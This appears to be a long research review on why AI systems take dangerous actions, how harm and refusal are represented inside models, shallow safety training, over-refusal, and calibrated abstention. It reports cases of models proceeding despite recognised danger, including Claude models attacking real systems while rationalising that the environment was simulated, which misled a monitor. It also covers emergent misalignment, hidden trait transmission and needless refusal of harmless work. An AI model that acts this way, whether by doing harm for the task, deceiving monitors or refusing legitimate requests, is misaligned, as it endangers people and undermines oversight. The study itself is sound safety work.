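A model that takes a dangerous action may have failed to detect the danger, detected it without acting on it, or prioritised finishing the task over avoiding the harm. Each explanation fits part of the evidence.

Models controlling the robot often failed to recognise the danger. Sun and colleagues found that the most frequent problem was misidentifying the object. GPT-6 Sol, for instance, never recognised the doll as a doll. In other trials, the model named the object but didn't think through what would happen to it. Models went along with the burner task in 174 runs and never mentioned pressure, explosion or fire, even though the same models bring up these hazards when they answer in text. Part of the reason may be that the models seem to check for danger once, at the start, and rarely again, since only 12 of the 214 refusals on the real robot came after the task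 had begun.

But recognition can't be the whole explanation, because some models went ahead after showing that they understood. In a third of the harmful tool calls in *Before Retrieval Begins*, the model also refused in writing in the same turn. A model that writes "I can't help with that" has evidently classified the request as harmful, yet it has already requested the page. On the robot, Claude Fable 5.1 read the labels on the ammonia and bleach in 21 of 22 trials and tried to pour them together in 18 of those. Reading a label is weaker evidence of understanding than writing a refusal, however. GPT-5.6 Sol correctly identified the doll in three trials and stabbed it anyway.

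The pull of the task is harder to observe directly. If it were the main cause, urging a model to use its tools should widen the gap, and reminding it of safety should narrow it. When Gupta and colleagues added safety reminders to the standing instructions, the gap narrowed in all five models, from 25% to 3% in Gemma and from 63% to 39% in Qwen. Encouraging tool use roughly doubled the gap in Mistral and Command-R but did not increase it in the other three. A safety reminder may also work by drawing attention to the danger, so these results fit more than one explanation.

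The best evidence on this point comes from Anthropic's September 2026 assessment of four incidents in which Claude models attacked real computer systems during hacking exercises. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. Anthropic's researchers returned to particular moments in the transcripts, edited the evidence the model saw, and reran the model from there.

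The results differed between models. Claude Opus 4.7 had realised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. It attacked much less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, apparently because it had not known this before. Claude Mythos 5 mostly carried on when the researchers made it clearer that the environment was real, even though it acknowledged more often that it might do harm. It stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable.

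Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation. The researchers showed fresh copies of the model the outputs it had received during the attack, one at a time and without the rest of the task, and the copies were much more likely to conclude that the system was real. So having a task to finish can affect recognition itself, by leading a model to interpret doubtful evidence in whatever way lets it continue. This makes it hard to tell from a model's reasoning whether it simply failed to recognize the situation or was swayed by the task. Mythos 5's account misled one of Anthropic's own monitoring systems.

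Some evidence suggests that training can reduce the problem. In a simulation of the incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, while two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in about 30%. Anthropic could not trace the biased reasoning to a single cause, but it suspects that newer models show less of it because of changes to its training exercises. Adding more alignment exercises to reinforcement learning reduced such reasoning on a test not used in training. This is modest evidence that practice across tasks carries over to action.

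### An experiment to tell the explanations apart

No study so far has varied both how much the model knows about the danger and how strongly the task pulls on it. An experiment could do so with the same model and the same scenes, for example the can on the burner. In half of the runs, the prompt would state the danger outright: the can holds compressed gas and will explode if it gets hot. Sun and colleagues named the objects but left the models to infer the consequences. Separately, in half of the runs, the prompt would say that leaving the task unfinished is fine and costs nothing. The explanations predict different results:

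| If the model ... | Stating the danger | Removing the pressure to finish |
|---|---|---|
| does not recognise the danger | More refusals | Little change |
| recognises it but does not act on it | Little change | Little change |
| recognises it but puts the task first | Little change | More refusals |

Every scene would need a harmless version, such as a can of soup in an open pan, with the same statement about pressure and a truthful note that this can is safe to heat. Otherwise, a model that refused whenever the prompt mentioned safety would appear to be responding to the danger. The tests would also need more runs than the robot study had. For an 80% chance of detecting a rise in refusals from 20% to 50%, researchers would need about 40 runs in each condition.

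The researchers could also check for the kind of bias that Anthropic found by showing the scene to a fresh copy of the model that has no task to perform and asking whether heating the can would be dangerous. If the copy answered yes but the working model wrote that the can was probably empty, the task would be distorting the working model's judgment, and giving it more information might not help.

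If neither change made a difference, the remaining possibility would be that the model's conclusions only weakly affect its actions. Researchers could test that by having the model write a verdict before each action and blocking the action whenever the verdict was "unsafe". They would need to compare this with runs in which the model is asked for the same verdict but no action is blocked, because the question alone might make the model think of the danger. In *Before Retrieval Begins*, a simple version of this block, cancelling every call that came with a written refusal, would have stopped a third of the harmful calls.

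## Is learned safety deep or superficial?

A model that writes a refusal but makes the harmful tool call anyway seems to be only superficially safe. Safety can be superficial in three senses, and a model can fit one without fitting the others. The model may react to alarming words without representing danger at all. Its safety training may have changed only the first few words of its answers, so that nothing stops it from continuing a harmful answer once it has started one. Or its safety may weaken easily when developers train it on something else.

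A model that reacts only to wording will miss any new danger described in harmless words. Even a model that recognises the danger may fail to stop once it has started a task, or may lose its caution at the next update.

### Reading harm inside a model

Researchers look for a representation of danger in a model's activations, the long list of numbers that each layer computes for each token. Such a list is a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. If harmful requests tend to lie in one part of this space and harmless ones in another, subtracting one average from the other gives a direction:

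$$v = \bar{x}_{\text{harmful}} - \bar{x}_{\text{harmless}}$$

The position of a new request $x$ along this direction is $s(x) = x \cdot v / \lVert v \rVert$. Suppose each list had only two numbers, with averages of (5, 2) for harmful requests and (1, 2) for harmless ones. Then $v$ is (4, 0), and a request at (4, 7) scores 4, which is closer to the harmful average's score of 5 than to the harmless average's score of 1. Researchers can also add a multiple of $v$ to the activations while the model runs to test whether the direction affects the model's behavior.

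*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) studied 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. In each, refusal largely depended on one direction in the model's activations. Removing this direction mostly stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. With it added, one Gemma model declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could be dangerous. But the harmful requests in this study were also the ones the models normally refused, so the direction could have represented harm, refusal or both.

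Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, distinguished how a model represents harmfulness from how it represents refusal by examining harmful requests that the model accepted and harmless ones that it refused. At the last token of the user's request, the model's internal representations of accepted harmful requests lay close to those of other harmful requests. At the last token before the answer, they lay close to those of other accepted requests. Refused harmless requests lay close to other harmless requests at the first position and to other refused requests at the second.

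They then asked models to answer "Certainly" or "No" to whether a harmless request could cause harm. An intervention that only pushes the model to refuse should favour "No", but one that makes it represent the request as harmful should favour "Certainly". Adding the harm direction changed the answer to "Certainly", whereas adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". A model can therefore refuse a request that it represents as harmless, and accept one that it represents as harmful. *HARC* (2026) reports the same separation between harm and refusal in some layers of models from five families.

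### Finer signals of harm

Models also distinguish kinds of harm. In *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, Howard, Su and colleagues (2026) trained a linear readout on the activations of Qwen2.5-7B to sort harmful requests into ten categories, such as harassment and identity hate. On 982 new requests, its average AUROC was 0.937. AUROC is the chance that the readout gives a higher score to a random request from the category than to a random request from outside it, so guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect readout gets 1. When the researchers shuffled the labels before training, the score fell to 0.497, which shows that the method doesn't produce high scores by itself.

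We learn less about danger from the readout than the figure suggests, because all the requests were harmful and the readout only had to distinguish one harmful topic from another. It already reached 0.903 after the first of the model's 28 layers, which suggests that fairly simple features of the wording carried most of the information.

A harder test uses harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a computer process. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) compares these with harmful requests that use similar words. A classifier that used only the wording had an AUROC of 0.54, barely better than guessing. The best readout from inside Falcon-Mamba, a 7-billion-parameter model, reached 0.99. So at least some models represent harm as more than a list of alarming words.

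Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety*, asked what the signals for particular kinds of harm do. They wrote pairs of requests on 11 kinds of risk, each pair differing mainly in intent. One pair asks for a hidden indoor operation to grow cannabis or to grow heirloom tomatoes. For each kind of risk $c$ they computed a direction $v_c$, and then removed the part that it shares with harm in general, whose direction has unit length and is written $\hat{v}_g$:

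$$\tilde{v}_c = v_c - (v_c \cdot \hat{v}_g)\,\hat{v}_g$$

Removing the shared signal from the signal for one kind of harm leaves a remainder specific to that kind. The researchers added these remainders to three models' activations for harmless requests. The remainders for hateful and adult content made the requests look harmful to all three models, but several others had almost no effect. For those kinds of harm, the model's judgment seems to rest mostly on the shared signal. A model would presumably have to rely on the shared signal to recognize a new kind of hazard too, because training would have given it no signal specific to that hazard.

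### Why a readable signal may go unused

A readout shows that information is present in a model's activations, but the model may not use it. To find out whether it does, researchers have to change the activations that carry the information and see whether the model's behaviour changes.

In Park and colleagues' experiments, the same signal sometimes had very different effects on a model's judgment of harm and on its refusals. In Qwen2.5-7B, the signal for hate and harassment raised the share of harmless requests that the model judged harmful by 60.6 percentage points, but led it to refuse only 1.0% of them. The signal for illegal activity raised harmful judgments by just 5.1 points and led to refusals in 7.1% of cases. Still, signals with a larger effect on judgment usually had a larger effect on refusal too, so the two are loosely connected. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*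 gives a clearer example of a gap between detecting harm and refusing. At one site inside Falcon-Mamba, a readout detected harm with an AUROC of 0.95, but that site did not control refusal.

Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, tested how much of a model's moral knowledge its refusals depend on. Reblitz-Richardson represented this knowledge as three directions drawn from moral stories, fables and ethical judgments, then copied increasingly large parts of it between matched requests in OLMo-3, a 7-billion-parameter model. The model's moral judgments changed more as the copied part grew, but its refusals changed no further once the copy included a single direction for harm. About three-quarters of what drove the refusals lay outside the moral directions.

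The order in which the two abilities developed fits this account. Published versions of OLMo-3 from throughout its training show that the moral directions had formed by the end of pretraining, before any safety training. The refusal direction was largely new, with a similarity of 0.155 to its closest earlier version, on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. The model thus learned about right and wrong during pretraining, and later training added refusals that used little of that knowledge.

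This causal test used only 42 pairs of requests and one model, and other models may work differently. In Llama-3.1-8B, refusal seemed to draw on much broader moral content. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, also found signs of a deeper change. When they removed the parameters that supported one kind of harmful answer, other kinds became rarer too, with limited damage to harmless abilities. This worked mainly in models that had been through safety training, so the training had reorganised something that different harms share. *EvalSafetyGap*, a 2026 survey, also finds mixed evidence: parts of refusal are localised in some models, but that doesn't mean safety as a whole is an added filter.

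Developers could try to bypass the weak connection by reading the harm signal directly and stopping the model whenever it is high. Zhao and colleagues built such a monitor. On harmful requests in persuasive wording, it was right 75% of the time with one model, against 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate safety classifier. But *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) argues that such monitors lose their advantage once all methods raise equally many false alarms. Persuasive wording pushed most requests below Llama Guard's warning threshold but hardly changed how it ranked them, so a fair comparison has to adjust the thresholds first.

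### The first words of an answer

A model that represents the danger and refuses may still have caution that is shallow in the second sense, if safety training has changed only how its answers begin. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) compared chat models with their base models, the versions that existed before safety training. Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its answers to 330 harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". Its base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests, but that share fell to between 2% and 16% when the researchers started its answers with a few words of refusal, depending on the words. The base model could already continue a refusal sensibly, so safety training could succeed by teaching it little more than the opening.

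To see whether training had taken this shortcut, they measured how much the two versions differ at each position $k$ of a harmful answer:

$$D_k = \sum_{w} \pi_{\text{trained}}(w \mid x, y_{<k}) \,\log \frac{\pi_{\text{trained}}(w \mid x, y_{<k})}{\pi_{\text{base}}(w \mid x, y_{<k})}$$

Here $x$ is the request, $y_{<k}$ the answer so far and $w$ a possible next token. Suppose the trained model begins with a refusal 96% of the time and the base model 30% of the time. If we count only whether the answer begins with a refusal, $D_1$ is about 1.0. If the two models later give the same word probabilities of 0.50 and 0.45, $D_k$ at that point is about 0.005, counting only whether that word comes next. Qi and colleagues found large differences at the first few tokens and much smaller ones after that. Once an answer had begun harmfully, for whatever reason, the trained models often carried on.

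Ordinary training does little to teach a model anything beyond refusing at the start of an answer. People who write example answers don't start a harmful one and then break off to refuse. In reinforcement learning, once the model's own answers reliably open with a refusal, it almost never reaches the middle of a harmful one, where it could be penalised. Base models also tend to continue whatever text they are given, and *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) proves that under this condition training changes the later tokens very little.

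This matters a great deal for new hazards, which often become visible only after a task has begun. A model that checks for danger only at the start will miss those. The models that controlled robot arms behaved much like this, since they rarely refused once the arms were moving.

### Training that reaches further

To fix this, Qi and colleagues trained a model on the kind of example that had been missing, answers that begin harmfully and then turn to a refusal. The differences between the trained and untrained models then extended further into the answer, and the trained model was often better at resisting attempts to get around its safety training.

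Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, changed the order of the training examples instead. Each example pairs a safe answer with an unsafe one, and counts as easy if the model's own answer is closer in meaning to the safe one. The model trains in three stages, from easy examples to hard ones. Compared with the standard method, this cut the rate of harmful answers to unfamiliar kinds of requests by an average of 13.6 percentage points. The effect extended beyond the first few tokens of an answer, and the models still refused almost no harmless requests. All three models had 8 or 9 billion parameters, so it is unclear how much a larger model would gain.

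Kumar and colleagues also found that two popular safety datasets were badly labelled for this purpose. In one, 82.2% of the preferred answers were unsafe, because "preferred" meant only the safer of two answers. Some shallow safety may therefore come from poor examples. But the researchers compared the training methods on a cleaned set, so cleaning doesn't explain why their ordering did better.

*ShallowDefend* (2026) describes a model that must write an assessment of the request and a decision before it replies. The effect of training spreads across the assessment, peaks near the decision and fades afterwards. When the researchers overwrote the decision, the reply became safer or less safe to match. The reply still depends heavily on a single decision, but the model now makes it after examining the request instead of at its first word.

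Models also seem to have knowledge about harm that they don't use while answering. According to *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025), a model's internal signal of harm grows stronger as a harmful answer continues. The signal is faint in the answer's own tokens but clear when researchers insert the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn. The marker seems to make the model reassess the answer, which it doesn't otherwise do while writing.

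Newer models are better at stopping misconduct that is already under way. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports tests in which a model receives a record of misaligned actions, presented as its own, and has to continue from there. GPT-5.2 avoided continuing the misconduct in about 94% of cases, compared with about 58% for the much older Claude 3 Haiku. Release date predicted the results better than size did. But even the models that stopped seldom mentioned what had gone wrong. Claude 4.5 Opus did so most often, in about 48% of cases, and most models did so in fewer than 10%. Stopping is safer than continuing, but if the model doesn't mention the harm, its user may not learn that there is damage to repair.

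### When later training wears caution away

Developers keep training models after making them safe, and even harmless data can weaken refusals. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) gives evidence that the underlying knowledge survives. After a short round of harmless training weakened refusals in two model families, 10 safety examples were enough to restore them, and 50 were enough after a much longer round. Placing a short fixed text in front of the model's output restored part of the refusal behaviour without any training. Since that text taught the model nothing about safety, the model must have kept what it needed to refuse. Zhao and colleagues found that retraining that reversed a model's refusals hardly changed its internal judgment of harm.

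The evidence so far concerns refusal in conversation. In *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, Plaut (2026) studied agents given requests that were mostly legitimate but easy to carry out dangerously. In one test, a user asks the agent to increase a patient's dose of a diabetes drug but doesn't say by how much. Qwen 2.5 7B guessed a dose and entered it in the record. This was typical of the 19 open models tested, which usually acted at the first opportunity instead of gathering information.

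Plaut trained four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters to prefer safe courses of action, and then trained them again to prefer helpful ones. With $S$ for the average safety score after each kind of training, the share of the safety gain that lasted is

$$\text{persistence} = \frac{S_{\text{safety, then helpfulness}} - S_{\text{helpfulness only}}}{S_{\text{safety only}} - S_{\text{helpfulness only}}}$$

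If the three scores were 2.3, 1.5 and 2.5 in the order they appear, persistence would be (2.3 − 1.5) / (2.5 − 1.5), or 80%. Persistence actually averaged 84% on tasks that were not in training, with a different AI judge from the one used in training. After safety training, Qwen asked the user to confirm the new dose.

By contrast, when safety training came second, it wiped out nearly all of the earlier gain in helpfulness. Across all the runs, models became less helpful roughly in proportion to their gains in safety, so some of the caution that lasted was probably over-caution. This tradeoff wasn't inevitable, since GPT-5.1 scored well on both measures in the same tasks. Plaut acknowledges that the helpfulness training may have been weak, which would make any earlier habit look durable. Still, an agent's habit of checking first may last better than a habit of refusing in chat, perhaps because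 checking also helps with many ordinary tasks.

### Two motives, one behaviour

*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* examines how well a character described in training documents survives later training. Baines, Bostock and colleagues invented a world in which an AI dispatcher assigns trading runs to ships' crews. One set of documents describes dispatchers who follow a charter, which favours qualified crews that have had fewer runs that year, and another describes dispatchers who choose the cheapest crew. After midtraining on one set, each model learned the job from 8,192 examples in which both motives lead to the same choice. The researchers then tested the models on cases where the motives conflict. In a second version of the training, 164 of the examples (2%) favoured the opposite motive.

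| Motive in the documents | Followed it after neutral examples | Followed it with 2% contrary examples |
|---|---|---|
| The charter | 90% | 13% |
| Profit | 92% | 46% |

The neutral examples are like a car's practice on snowy roads, where a rule about whiteness and a rule about grip produce the same driving. Encouragingly, midtraining largely determined which motive the model learned from them. But because these examples fit both motives equally well, the 164 contrary examples were the only evidence in the last stage about which motive was right. They outweighed 190 million tokens of documents.

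When asked about the charter in conversation, the model that had mostly stopped following it endorsed it about as often as the model that still followed it, so questioning them would not have revealed the difference in their behavior.

The researchers also tested how far a written principle applies beyond the examples by training models on demonstrations of only five of the charter's seven rules. Midtraining raised compliance with the other two from 19% to 53% in GLM-4.5-Air, the largest model, and from 26% to 37% in a smaller Gemma model. The gains shrank when the midtraining documents described those two rules without showing anyone following them. This is discouraging for caution in particular, because demonstrations can't include a danger that nobody foresaw.

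Most of the experiments ran only once, and a charter about fairness among ships' crews has little to do with physical danger. Anthropic's work on character training found more lasting effects. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* also cites work by Korbak and colleagues at OpenAI, who found that the effects of midtraining tended to disappear once models had learned to reason at length.

### Narrow training with broad effects

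A few thousand bad examples in one field can damage a model's behaviour in others, which suggests that learned behaviour is more than a collection of separate rules. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 programming examples in which the assistant supplied code with security flaws and didn't mention them. The model then gave misaligned answers, such as that AI should enslave humans, to 20% of a set of questions unrelated to programming. The original model gave none. In the more capable GPT-4.1, the rate was about 50%. The researchers call this emergent misalignment.

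Control experiments suggest that the cause is the assistant's apparent intentions. Models trained on secure code stayed well behaved, and so did models trained on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for example to teach a class. The request made the assistant's answer helpful rather than deceptive. This fits the persona selection account, because the same code suggests a different character depending on whether the user asked for it.

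The misaligned models usually still refused openly harmful requests. Models trained to stop refusing complied with harmful requests but did not become broadly malicious. A test of refusals alone would therefore have missed the change in disposition, much as the conversations about the charter missed the change in motive.

Emergent misalignment is bad news for safety, but it is also some of the best evidence that language models have broad dispositions that training can shift. It suggests that the effects of narrow training in careful behaviour could spread too, as those of Anthropic's training on ethical advice seem to have done. But misalignment spreads unevenly. Misaligned answers were more common when a question's format resembled the training examples. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's activations before the narrow training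 partly predicted which questions it would later answer badly. Training can therefore shift a disposition more in some situations than in others, and caution could weaken unevenly too.

Developers can't always spot the training data that will cause such a shift. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* describes a misaligned model that wrote sequences of numbers. The researchers removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666, and trained another model on the rest. That model could still become misaligned. Inspecting new training data therefore can't establish that a model will remain cautious after training on it, so developers have to retest the model's behaviour after each round of training.

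## What does broader caution cost?

A system that refused everything unfamiliar would have fewer accidents, so fewer accidents alone don't show that caution has carried over. The larger character-trained Gemma model seemed careful, but it also turned down every favourable gamble. The EnvTrap guard may have kept the robots from completing some safe tasks.

Any claim of transferable caution should report two error rates. The missed-hazard rate is the share of dangerous cases in which the system goes ahead. The needless-stop rate is the share of safe cases in which it refuses, stops or asks. Suppose researchers test two robots on 100 scenes with hazards absent from their training, and on 100 matching scenes that are safe:

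| | Robot A | Robot B |
|---|---|---|
| Accidents avoided in 100 dangerous scenes | 90 | 90 |
| Missed-hazard rate | 10% | 10% |
| Needless stops in 100 safe scenes | 15 | 75 |
| Needless-stop rate | 15% | 75% |
| Needless stops per accident avoided, if 1 scene in 50 is dangerous | 8 | 41 |

Most unfamiliar situations are safe, so B makes many more needless stops than A in practice. If 20 of every 1,000 unfamiliar situations are dangerous, both robots avoid 18 accidents, but A stops needlessly 147 times and B 735 times. A test that counted only accidents would rate them as equal. B's owner would probably soon start overriding the robot.

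The WAtcher tests use balanced accuracy, a score that combines the two rates. A scores 87.5% and B scores 57.5%, not much better than guessing. Researchers should also measure both rates on familiar scenes. If the robot makes many more needless stops when scenes are new but harmless, it is reacting to newness more than to danger.

### Needless refusal in 2026

Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, measured how often 21 open language models refused harmless requests and how often they gave unsafe answers to harmful ones. Most of the models were small and fairly old. The two rates were almost uncorrelated across the models (−0.03). On one benchmark, Llama-3-8B refused 11.1% of harmless requests and gave unsafe answers to 0.3% of harmful ones, while DeepSeek-R1-7B refused 0.3% and gave unsafe answers to 29.7%. Airavata, an Indian model, did badly on both measures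 (40.7% and 11.7%), and Qwen-2.5-7B did well on both (0.8% and 0.2%).

So how often a model refuses doesn't necessarily show how safe it is. But this comparison is between models that differ in how well they recognise harm. If a single model is required to be more certain before it acts, it will usually take fewer harmful actions but refuse more harmless requests.

The commercial models of 2026 rarely refuse the harmless requests in the older public tests. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, tested six of them on 5,914 harmless prompts in August and found that the classic tests hardly distinguish between the models any more. But a filter that screens requests before they reach Claude Opus 5 blocked 517 of these prompts, or 8.7%. Testing the model alone would miss those refusals, although the user is still turned away.

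Refusal rates can be very different in specialised subjects. *RefusalBench* (2026) tested models on biology research prompts, including 12 harmless ones that each model received five times. Claude Opus 4.7 refused the harmless prompts 91.7% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused them 41.7% of the time. The published totals imply that both models refused in all 120 trials with the other prompts. Like the two robots, the models were equally cautious when prompts were not harmless but differed greatly in how often they refused harmless ones. The test used only 12 harmless prompts, and both models now have successors, but a general test of needless refusal would not have revealed this problem.

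### How sure is sure enough?

How many needless stops are worth accepting depends on how bad a mistake would be. Suppose a system earns 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining, and loses $L$ points for a wrong answer. If its chance of being right is $p$, answering earns $p - L(1-p)$ on average. That is better than abstaining only if

$$p > \frac{L}{1+L}$$

The system should answer when its confidence is above 50% at $L = 1$, above about 91% at $L = 10$, and above about 99% at $L = 100$.

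The formula includes no penalty for abstaining, but there usually is one when somebody is waiting for the result. If each abstention loses $c$ points, the threshold falls to $(L-c)/(1+L)$. With $L = 10$ and $c = 1$, it is about 82% instead of 91%.

Capable models can fail to apply this rule even when they know the penalty. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, told 11 leading models of the time, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, that wrong answers carried a penalty of up to 100 points. The models typically abstained on less than 1% of questions, even with error rates above 10%. On 1,273 medical questions, none of them ever abstained, whatever the penalty. They did somewhat better on graduate-level science, where GPT-4o's abstention rate rose from 5% with no stated penalty to 21% at the highest penalty.

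*Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* (Wu, Tam and colleagues, 2025) found a similar failure in six models from 2024. When right answers earned nothing and wrong ones lost a point, the models should always have refused, but on hard science questions they did so only 6% to 42% of the time. They also refused some questions when wrong answers carried no penalty. In a gambling game with the same payoffs but no question to answer, they refused 93% to 99% of the losing bets. The models could therefore do the arithmetic but didn't apply it while solving a problem.

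Splitting the work into separate prompts for answering, estimating confidence and weighing the payoffs helped when stakes were high. On the science questions, with a penalty of 8 for a wrong answer, the average score rose from −3.47 to −1.31 (a perfect score is 1). When a right answer earned 8 points and a wrong one lost 1, the score fell from 0.40 to 0.36, so this method also made the models a little too cautious.

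### Training a model to hesitate

Mohamadi and colleagues' remedy, Reinforced Hesitation, puts the penalty into training. Ordinary reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, so a guess is never worse than admitting ignorance. Reinforced Hesitation gives 1, 0 and $-L$, as in the threshold formula. The researchers trained a separate copy of a model at each penalty, first on logic puzzles and then on competition mathematics. These are the results for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on 2,538 mathematics problems:

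| Penalty $L$ | Certainty needed | Right | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 88.5% | 0.1% | 11.4% |
| 1 | 50% | 87.6% | 6.1% | 6.3% |
| 2 | 67% | 85.8% | 8.2% | 6.1% |
| 5 | 83% | 81.8% | 13.0% | 5.2% |
| 10 | 91% | 62.9% | 34.4% | 2.8% |

Raising the penalty from 0 to 1 almost halved the number of wrong answers and lost fewer than one in a hundred right answers. Each further increase lost roughly five to nine right answers for every wrong one it prevented.

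The model trained at $L = 10$ usually abstained on 878 of the problems. The model trained without a penalty got those right 75% of the time, so many of the abstentions look needless in hindsight. But at that penalty, answering raises the score only if accuracy is above about 91%, and answering all 878 would have lost about 1.7 points per problem. Abstaining was therefore reasonable for a model that couldn't tell which of its answers were wrong. A fair test of over-caution has to give the system some way to tell which cases are safe.

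Training can also make a model too cautious. On the logic puzzles, the copy trained at $L = 10$ for a time abstained on 97% of the easy puzzles. That rate later fell to about 10%, while the copy still abstained on more than 95% of the hard puzzles, which suggests that it had learned to tell easy puzzles from hard ones. The copy trained at $L = 20$ never recovered and abstained on every puzzle.

An abstention does less harm if another system can take over. The researchers gave each mathematics problem to the most cautious copy first, then passed it to the next most cautious if it went unanswered, and so on. This chain got 90.0% right with an average of 1.58 attempts per problem. The last copy almost never abstains, so the share of wrong answers rose to 10.0%. Ending the chain one copy earlier gave 88.5% right and 6.9% wrong.

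### A disposition or a fixed setting?

At each test penalty, the copy that scored highest had trained at or near that penalty. With no penalty for errors, the copy trained without a penalty averaged 0.89 points per problem and the copy trained at $L = 10$ averaged 0.64. With a 10-point penalty per error, the same copies averaged −0.20 and 0.39. The copy trained at exactly the test penalty scored highest in three of five comparisons, and a copy trained at a neighbouring penalty scored slightly higher in the other two.

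A cautious person takes more care with a chainsaw than with a bread knife. To test whether one model could adjust its caution in this way, Mohamadi and colleagues trained a copy with a penalty that varied from problem to problem and was stated in the prompt. It abstained more when the stated penalty was higher, but its abstention rate varied by only 8 percentage points, compared with 34 across the separate copies, so it had mostly learned one compromise level of caution. A copy trained at the average penalty, 3.6, scored slightly better.

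The setting did carry over to new material, though. In a third experiment, the researchers trained a small model on short medical questions, typically about ten words long, and tested it on patient case descriptions of more than a hundred words. At $L = 2$, it was right on 75.5% of the short questions it chose to answer and 72.8% of the long ones, both above the required 67%. At $L = 5$, the figures were 87.0% and 85.7%, both above the required 83%, but it answered only about 6% of the long questions.

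Training gave the model a standard of certainty that it could apply to a new kind of question, but little ability to adjust that standard to the stakes. That would be good enough for a system whose tasks are all similarly important. An agent that might face anything from a typing error to a gas leak also needs to judge the stakes, which the researchers supplied in this study as a number.

### Leaning towards caution and responding to danger

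Outside question answering, Sun, Min and colleagues (2026) distinguished how cautious a system is overall from how sensitive it is to danger in *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*. They had six models and 100 people fly a simulated drone in hidden wind, decide how urgently patients needed treatment, and invest money. In each task, participants rated the danger from 0 to 100 and made choices that the researchers scored from 1 (most cautious) to 5 (boldest).

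From these data they fitted a curve $E(x)$, the expected choice when the perceived danger is $x$, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Sensitivity is how steeply the choices become more cautious as the danger rises. The lean is the average height of the curve:

$$\text{lean} = \int_0^1 E(x)\,dx$$

A system that always chooses 2 has a lean of 2 and no sensitivity. A system whose choices fall steadily from 5 when there is no danger to 1 when the danger is extreme has a lean of 3. It is less cautious on average than the first system, but it distinguishes danger from safety, which the first does not.

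In all three tasks, five of the six models kept the same order in how far they leaned towards caution. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the most cautious of the five, followed by DeepSeek V3.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-Max and GPT-5.2. The sixth, Grok 4, was the boldest of all the models with the drone and the most cautious with patients and money. Every model became more cautious as it perceived more danger, but the models that responded most strongly differed from task to task. No model stood out as consistent in both lean and sensitivity to danger.

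This evidence is limited because it comes from only six models and three tasks. In the drone task, the models also rated the danger after flying, so a bad flight could have raised the rating. But if the pattern holds more widely, it is discouraging, because the lean toward stopping carried over best and is the less useful part of caution. A stronger lean makes a system stop more often in both dangerous and safe situations. Only better recognition of danger, or a stronger response to it, can reduce missed hazards without adding needless stops.

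### Letting the user set the level

If models don't adjust their caution well by themselves, a person could adjust it for them. SCARED's users do this for simulated agents by setting a safety budget. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, built a similar control for language models. The user picks a number $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, and training aims to improve the average score of the worst share $\alpha$ of the model's possible answers:

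$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(Z) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,Z \mid Z \le q_\alpha\,\right]$$

$Z$ is an answer's score, and a share $\alpha$ of answers score $q_\alpha$ or lower. Suppose one model scores 9 on nine answers and −1 on a tenth, while another scores 7 on all ten. At $\alpha = 1$ all the answers count, and the first model has the higher average, 8 to 7. At $\alpha = 0.1$ only the worst answer counts, so the second model scores higher, 7 to −1.

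The researchers trained a single model at five values of $\alpha$ and tested it at four values in between. They fed $\alpha$ into additional weights, which made the model about 1% larger, rather than writing it in the prompt. In a test of harmlessness at $\alpha = 0.2$, the adjustable model scored 8.54, almost the same as a model trained for that level alone (8.58). A model trained only at $\alpha = 0.9$ scored 5.57. An untrained model whose prompt stated the level scored 0.98, so training worked far better than an instruction, as it did with Reinforced Hesitation.

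The main experiments used a tiny model with 70 million parameters, though larger ones with up to 8 billion gave similar results. A bigger limitation is that the harmlessness score counts only harm and does not penalize needless refusals. A model trained for the strictest level, $\alpha = 0.1$, scored 9.14 at the relaxed level of 0.8, where the adjustable model scored 9.19, so by this measure there is almost no reason ever to relax. The main results include no rate of needless refusal, so they show that the control makes a model safer but not how much help users lose.

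A control that can make a model more careful can also make it less careful. Liu, Wu and colleagues recommend that in fields such as medicine, users should choose only from a range of settings that has passed safety checks. They leave open how to choose the right level within that range. The threshold formula can help when someone can estimate how bad a mistake would be, but nobody can estimate that for a hazard they haven't foreseen.
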